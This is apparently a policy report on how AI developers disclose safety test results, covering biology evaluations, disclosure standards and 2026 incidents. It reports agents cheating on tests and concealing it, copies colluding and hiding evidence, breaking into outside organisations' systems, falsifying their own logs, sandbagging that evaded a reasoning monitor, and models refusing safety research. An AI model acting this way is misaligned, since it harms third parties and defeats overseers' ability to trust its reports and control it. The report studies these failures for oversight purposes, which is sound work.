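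The third column adjusts for Astra's frequent refusals. OpenAI counts a response as correct whenever the model refused or gave only a safe partial reply, which produces a deliberately high estimate. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.3%), and the adjustment adds 16 more. It would have needed to get 11 of those 16 right to beat the threshold, and nobody knows whether it could have.

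OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold and treats Astra as High "precautionarily", adding that laboratory trials might eventually change this. It believes two of the three are close to saturation, meaning models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. The virology test may also be close to saturation. xAI reported a score of 60% on it for Grok 4 in August 2025, a year before Astra, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. These models probably differ much more in biological ability than those scores suggest.

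The next level, "Critical", covers helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI tested for it with four prediction tasks and used the best result from versions of the model, including one trained not to refuse. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on virus shells, 0.40 against 0.60 on a human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on how well bat coronaviruses enter cells. On a task about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against 9.40.

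How comfortable these margins are depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds. The company calls them preliminary and based them on internal discussion and expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for the three newest tasks. The card gives no date for the thresholds on those three tasks, so readers can't check whether OpenAI set them before it saw the scores.

The virus shell task shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions made by the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. On OpenAI's version, Astra scores 0.528 and ESM-2 scores 0.288, but OpenAI reports Astra's result as below its threshold. The versions differ, and OpenAI's is easier in one respect because the model can learn from 5,000 labelled examples. Still, a reader who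 saw only "notable" in one card and "below threshold" in the other might wrongly conclude that the first model was more dangerous.

Reading low scores as low ability also assumes that the model tried. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the biology tests, but it does mean that OpenAI might not have noticed if it had.

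The card also includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but scored slightly lower than OpenAI's previous model on two other question sets. SecureBio tested an earlier version of Astra and left refused questions out of the calculation instead of counting them as correct, so the card contains three scores for much the same virology test: 55.8%, 57.8% and 63.1%. All three are far above the experts' scores, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

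### What the cards leave out

Anthropic reports the results of its human exercises almost entirely in words. Experts scored the model's help on a standard scale, but Anthropic says only that it was "moderate" or "at or near specialist-level". In the chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for either group, so readers cannot judge the result. With only three people in the comparison group, the difference could easily be due to who happened to be in it.

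The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Google's brief account of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages, but found that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. OpenAI's card gives many scores and refers to earlier laboratory studies with people, but its biology section doesn't report what those studies found.

A card may also contain little information about whether the safeguards were running. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in a separate risk report. Even a perfect score on a filter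 test would not have revealed the gap, because these tests only measure filters that are switched on.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., August 2025) proposed a common standard for reporting these tests, in response to reports that gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, which cover how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the testers worked to elicit the model's ability, how the model scored, how people or other systems scored, and what the developer concluded. The standard includes examples for developers to imitate, and outsiders can use it as a checklist.

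*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included details that the others left out. This weakens the claim that certain details are too dangerous to publish, since a rival had often published the same kind of detail. All three reports came out before the standard, so it would be unfair to treat the gaps as failures to comply.

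The 2026 cards cover many of these points well. OpenAI states the number of questions, the human scores and the effect of refusals, and reports faults in its own tests. It retired one test because early versions of the model inferred from the name of a software setting that each problem had exactly one right answer. Anthropic gives time limits, text allowances and the number of attempts for its research tasks, but refers readers to previous cards for its older tests.

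STREAM's main limitation is that its first version covers only benchmarks, which are tests a model takes without human participants. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended mostly on exercises with people. A developer could therefore meet every STREAM criterion and still give only a brief, qualitative description of its most important evidence.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong scores translate into practical help in the laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience carried out laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups: 76 were allowed to use the internet without AI, and 77 were allowed to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety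 filters off. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

Participants got goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous.

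Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results are weak evidence that AI gives novices no advantage, although a company could quote them accurately as proof. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. As a result, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a true doubling of the odds of success.

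Other figures in the same paper could support a more alarming reading. The researchers combined the data from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the main sequence, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Among the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others.

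That figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce success by a quarter or more than double it. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate for completing all three main tasks is 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project.

The two quotations are compatible. AI probably gave novices modest help with individual steps, and the trial was too small to show whether that help lets more people complete all the steps. A fair summary would include the counts, both intervals and the date of the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

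### Knowledge and the ability to do harm

Hong and colleagues conclude that question sets may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

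In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb.

One success shows that a determined amateur can get past the barrier, but it doesn't show how many others failed. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to growing living cells. Hong's results partly support both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the people without AI managed it. Almost everyone failed at assembling DNA and producing a virus.

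Developers reply that they allow for this uncertainty by acting early. Anthropic switched on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. OpenAI's treatment of Astra as High follows the same logic. If a question set exaggerates the danger, some filtering will be unnecessary and will frustrate legitimate biologists, but this is much less serious than underestimating the danger.

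That answer works well for the lower thresholds but less well for CB-2, where Anthropic had strong evidence on both sides and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It could just as naturally have concluded that it could not rule this out. Anthropic did add filters to Fable 5 that send advanced biology requests to a weaker model, so it took a precaution without declaring the threshold crossed. The filters matter more to the public than the declaration, but a law that based duties on the declaration would not account for this.

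Better tests would measure harm more directly. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Evidence of actual misuse would also help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster WDBO. This suggests that the concern is not hypothetical, though this is the company's own account and covers only attempts it caught.

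### The case for withholding detail

Some details should stay secret. An attacker can learn something from a test question about a dangerous pathogen, especially if the answer is included. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models. Publishing a full transcript of an expert planning an attack with a model's help would be worse than publishing test questions, with or without answers.

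Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic explains that the full version contains information that could help threat actors, as well as proprietary company information and preliminary analyses. Readers of a public version usually can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular omission.

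Security is a poor reason for withholding scores, and OpenAI published one for each of its biology tests. Anthropic's choices are hard to explain on security grounds. In its card, Anthropic identified the stages of an attack plan where the model helped most and least, but omitted the experts' numerical ratings. An attacker would probably find the stages more useful than the ratings. Anthropic may have a better reason for omitting them, such as a worry that readers would mistake an average of a few opinions for a precise measurement, but it could address that by publishing the number of experts and the spread of their scores.

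Researchers can publish more when they test with harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues used a virus that does not cause disease and released their analysis code. OpenAI's prediction tasks use a human protein and viruses that cannot spread between people. But the results are less informative about weapons, as OpenAI acknowledges for each of these tasks.

When nothing can substitute for the secret material, an outsider can read it and publish an assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence and tried to mark where it affected METR's conclusions. Under similar rules, SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could use and whether the developer paid, and it says publicly if its access was inadequate.

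The LessWrong reviewers wanted an outside check of Mythos 5.1 and found no sign that Anthropic had arranged one for chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders early access to test for other dangers. An outside biologist who saw the experts' ratings could tell the public whether "moderate" was a fair description without revealing any of the plans.

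## Published test results on AI agents and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Giving an agent a hard task shows how much it can do, but testers also need to know what it will do when the permitted methods fail. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Published results had already shown that one of the models involved often cheated, but they gave readers little reason to expect it to attack a company unconnected to the test.

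### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, it estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not mean the model can run for ten hours.

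GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
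| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR trusts |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants the work done properly. This may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, but counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do.

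Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are meant to represent 16 hours or more of work, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. A company summarising its tests could have accurately quoted only the 11.3-hour figure, and a reader would have thought the model weaker than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored at least 16 hours.

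The cheating was more useful than the time horizon for predicting behaviour. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On 21 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. A tester who relied on the models' reasoning or on asking them could easily record a cheat as a success.

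### Evaluation awareness

Agents can also work out that they are in a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its environment. In April, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to hide its own involvement. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

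This can make a good score almost meaningless. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it treats a situation as real. The tester would see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs, while users would face a rate closer to 5%.

Awareness of being tested can also make a score misleadingly bad, because a model might take more risks if it believes nobody can get hurt. Results also depend on the instructions and software a model runs with. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A result from one set-up would therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in the other.

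AISI tried to make its scenarios more convincing when it tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, according to an unofficial summary by Nexairi Mentis. The models' difficulty in telling the two apart makes the result more credible. But two Claude models frequently refused to do the research, which gave them fewer opportunities to sabotage it.

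OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra measures a related behaviour, what the company calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes in its reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that the measure counts only what the model writes down. The company also removed a plot comparing models and added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

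The limit on what OpenAI can count is serious for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a future card reports less metagaming, the model may have stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them.

### What readers could know before July

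METR's post of 26 June, which gave the three time horizons, also contained the best warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. A careful reader could have inferred that several copies might cooperate in breaking rules.

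The bad behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch anything worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR said it would worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

This was a reasonable argument, but OpenAI's later account weakens it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 26 June, the day METR published its post, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. METR's praise for the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" was accurate, since OpenAI monitored most of its employees' use of coding agents, but the company did not run those monitors on the hacking tests that led to the July attack.

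METR did not claim to provide formal oversight. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, and the company could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on its confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

In the biology section of Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, experts observed that the model sometimes noticed a flaw in a request and went ahead anyway. This was a faint hint of the model's later behavior, but far from a prediction that it would attack strangers' computers.

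### The incidents

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an academic test of hacking ability. The company had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. Many agents that should have worked alone found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI staff traced a security alert to the agents on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after the public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

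OpenAI initially attributed the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI said the attack came mainly from an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never meant to release.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its hacking tests. A mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dated the tests back to April. At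 least one breach therefore probably happened before Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card, which could not warn readers about it because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

AISI then had an incident of its own while running one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. This happened in about 8% of runs, but that figure is an average across models and is not the rate for Mythos 5.

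According to OpenAI, the instructions in that exercise listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and not told the models to stay off the internet. Axios reports these details in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's objection that outside tests had taken place "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

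The objection is fair when applied to what ChatGPT customers should expect, but it does not address the risk that testing poses to other companies, such as Hugging Face. Developers have to run some tests with reduced safeguards, so testing can be dangerous in itself, and model cards had given outsiders little information about that danger.

### What the later reports added

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, including some that reflected badly on it. One was that the warning signs from May had not reached the managers who handled a related security problem in early July, which Axios made the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the claim is about a system OpenAI was running after the attack, when it already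 knew what to look for.

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The misbehaviour therefore came mostly from agents that were unlikely to succeed honestly. A safety test containing only solvable tasks could miss this misbehaviour completely, however many tasks it contained.

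OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most took part anyway, and a few refused.

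The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the attack did not raise their scores, and nobody could have detected it from a table of ExploitGym results.

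Investigators found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of them. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But an auditor, or an AI Office official checking the sample outputs in a Model Report, would be reading the same kind of record and would need to know whether the agent could have changed it.

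METR described the limits of the outside review at length. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says that nothing important was removed without an explanation in the text. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This was one of the models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admitted considering, while drafting, whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

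The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has argued that a full investigation should answer both questions and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, but does not have to publish their answers.

### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built new tests after the attack and ran them on GPT-6 Astra. In one test, it gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a decoy answer in the surrounding system. An honest model should leave the decoy alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In its release overview, OpenAI described Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

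AISI tested Astra before its release and found the opposite pattern. In a simulation, AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block these attacks.

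| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy answer in very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or restriction at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks, without a policy on asking for approval | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
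| Completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI notes that its decoy test involved only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. It had not trained Astra specifically for that test, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned to avoid situations that resemble the July attack without learning a general rule against attacking outsiders.

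Astra is also better at hacking, and a weaker model that starts an attack may not be able to finish it. In December, AISI reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But ability cannot be the whole explanation, because in the September tests Astra also attempted unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

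It would also be wrong to quote 29.2% as the rate at which Astra violates a clear ban, because that figure appears to come from less explicit instructions. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks "occasionally". According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before the model proposed the attack, so the scenario put it in a difficult position from the start.

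Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI said the main limitation of its results was the model's awareness of the simulation. It considered it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

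The full system card included AISI's finding that Astra sometimes pursued out-of-scope actions even when the scope was explicit, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group. OpenAI's overview listed seven important points about the model's safety but did not mention this finding, so readers on the day of release had to look elsewhere for it. AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. If a law requires only a summary, a developer can write one like the overview, which includes the developer's own favourable comparison but omits the outsider's unfavourable one.

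Outside tests need the same scrutiny. For the December test, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of $50. Help Net Security gave medians of 15.4 hours and $168, so TRT Haber's figures probably describe an unusually fast run. AISI also disclosed that a fault in the simulated network had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before the mid-November release, but the results came out about two weeks after customers had started using the model.

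### Models that never reached the public

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to publish test results at release would not have required a report on it. The same applies to Anthropic's internal model while it remains unreleased. California requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but the summaries are confidential.

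The disclosure duty would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A good report at GPT-5.6 Sol's release might have included what METR published in June, when it found a high rate of cheating and some concealment but had no reliable measure of the model's ability. A poor report might have said only that the model had not reached OpenAI's highest risk level. The figure that best describes the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems, 55.4%, became public only in September, in its successor's system card.

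On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (summarised in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI appears to have used the tests as intended, by holding the model back when they revealed a problem. But because it cancelled the release, no disclosure duty tied to release would apply, and the public had to learn about the tests from journalists.

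If developers publish results only for models they release, the public record will consist almost entirely of models that passed. Readers will see few cases where a test stopped a release, so they will find it hard to judge how strict the tests are. People already using GPT-6 Astra also had a practical reason to want the results for GPT-6.1, a closely related model that had trouble with the same kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. A duty tied to release would have required OpenAI to report on GPT-6.2 Astra when it released that model in November, but OpenAI could have written the report without explaining what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1.

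## When a published result is evidence of safety

Passing a safety test is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to pass, however accurately the developer reports the result. Supporters and critics of disclosure laws mostly agree on what developers publish, but disagree about what it proves. Supporters think test results let outsiders judge a model's risks, while critics think the results mainly reassure people who cannot check them. Either view can be right, depending on the test.

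### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe ones would pass. How strongly a pass indicates safety depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models also pass.

| Dangerous models that pass | Dangerous models among all that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
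|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 of 860 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 50 of 905 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 90 of 945 | 9.5% | 18% |

Passing a strict test, which only 5% of dangerous models pass, cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. Passing a lax test, which 90% of dangerous models pass, leaves that chance almost unchanged. Failing the lax test nearly doubles it, but the public rarely sees failing results.

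Readers who start from a different estimate can do the same calculation with odds:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (chance that a dangerous model passes ÷ chance that a safe model passes)

A 10% risk means starting odds of 1 to 9. If half of dangerous models pass, the figure in brackets is 0.53, and the odds fall to about 1 to 17, a risk of 5.5%. Someone who started with an estimate of 30% would still put the risk at 18%. Two people can therefore read the same system card correctly and disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

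Developers can usually estimate how often a harmless model passes a test, but they have few models known to be dangerous to try it on. Indirect evidence sometimes indicates how often a dangerous model would pass. The trial with 153 novices had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, so such a model would have "passed" about 64% of the time. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor caught less than 11% of the cases. A clean report from that monitor would belong near the bottom row of the table, at least for models that hide their abilities in the same way.

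In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), AI Lab Watch said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe. It also said they put too little effort into elicitation. This makes a dangerous model more likely to pass, and outsiders could not tell how weak the elicitation had been.

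More tests help only if they have different blind spots. If a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of two independent tests, a model that passes both has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If whatever makes one test miss the danger also makes the other miss it, the chance stays near 5.5%. Evaluation awareness could cause this problem across all the tests in a system card, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the rest.

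### No failures in a thousand trials

Developers often report that a model never misbehaved in a test. This is more reassuring when the test included more trials. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who has seen no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

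A model that completes 100 trials without a failure could still fail 3% of the time, and one that completes 1,000 could still fail 0.3% of the time. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A reader who sees "0%" in a system card therefore needs to know the number of trials, because after only 50 the true rate could be about 6%.

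The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. Testers' prompts almost never are, because testers write them to cover particular dangers, often by varying a few originals. A thousand prompts made by translating 100 requests into ten languages may provide little more evidence than 100 trials if the model responds to each translation in the same way.

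Attackers try many approaches and share one that works. A failure that testers would have met once in 100,000 prompts can then happen every time someone uses that approach. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) gives role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns as examples of realistic misuse, and a set of single questions would miss both.

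In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) described safety benchmarks as less mature than tests of general ability. He cited a survey of 144 safety evaluations and cautioned that many tests cover very narrow subjects and that many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He also warned that expert adversaries may get around a fixed benchmark, and recommended red-teaming and monitoring after release. Checking a random sample of real conversations would come closer to meeting the assumptions behind the 3/n rule, but the results would arrive only after people had started using the model.

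### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might disclose the quality of their goods without a law to make them. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own. If customers assume a silent developer scores 50, the average, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the remaining silent developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developers stay silent, and customers take silence as a bad sign.

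There would be little need for disclosure laws if customers could treat an AI developer's silence as a sign of bad results. But they can do that only if they know the developer has a score to publish, and outsiders usually cannot tell which tests a developer ran. A developer that publishes nothing about self-replication may have found a worrying result, or may never have tested for it.

Outsiders also cannot tell how many attempts preceded a published result. A developer might run five independent versions of a test and publish only the best result. If a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each version, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one. Even if every published number is accurate, a reader who knew only about the published version would use the figures in the table to estimate the risk at 5.5%, when the estimate should be about 9.7%.

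Good companies may also decide against publishing their results. *Incomplete Disclosure* examined restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades. The better A-grade restaurants tended not to, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out. The researchers concluded that a mix of signalling and "countersignalling" best explained this pattern. Under countersignalling, the best restaurants may have felt they had nothing to prove. A well-known AI company might similarly expect customers to trust it without a system card.

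Requiring publication would make a developer's silence less ambiguous, but it might also discourage testing. In 1994 Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar, analysed how disclosure rules affect a seller's incentive to learn about its own goods. A developer with no duty to publish can run a test, advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If it had to publish, a bad result could reduce its sales, so it may prefer not to run the test.

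This is a serious objection to a law that makes developers publish the results of whatever tests they run. It applies to SB 53, but less to the EU's AI Act, because the Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk.

### What audits of developers' reports have found

The broadest audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

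The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, with 14 each. The questions about testing show how much less companies disclose about risk than about ability:

| Information about the main model | Companies that disclosed it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests run before release, published at release | 4 |
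| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The four companies that published risk tests on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Outsiders could repeat only IBM's tests. Some of the other companies may have withheld prompts for security reasons.

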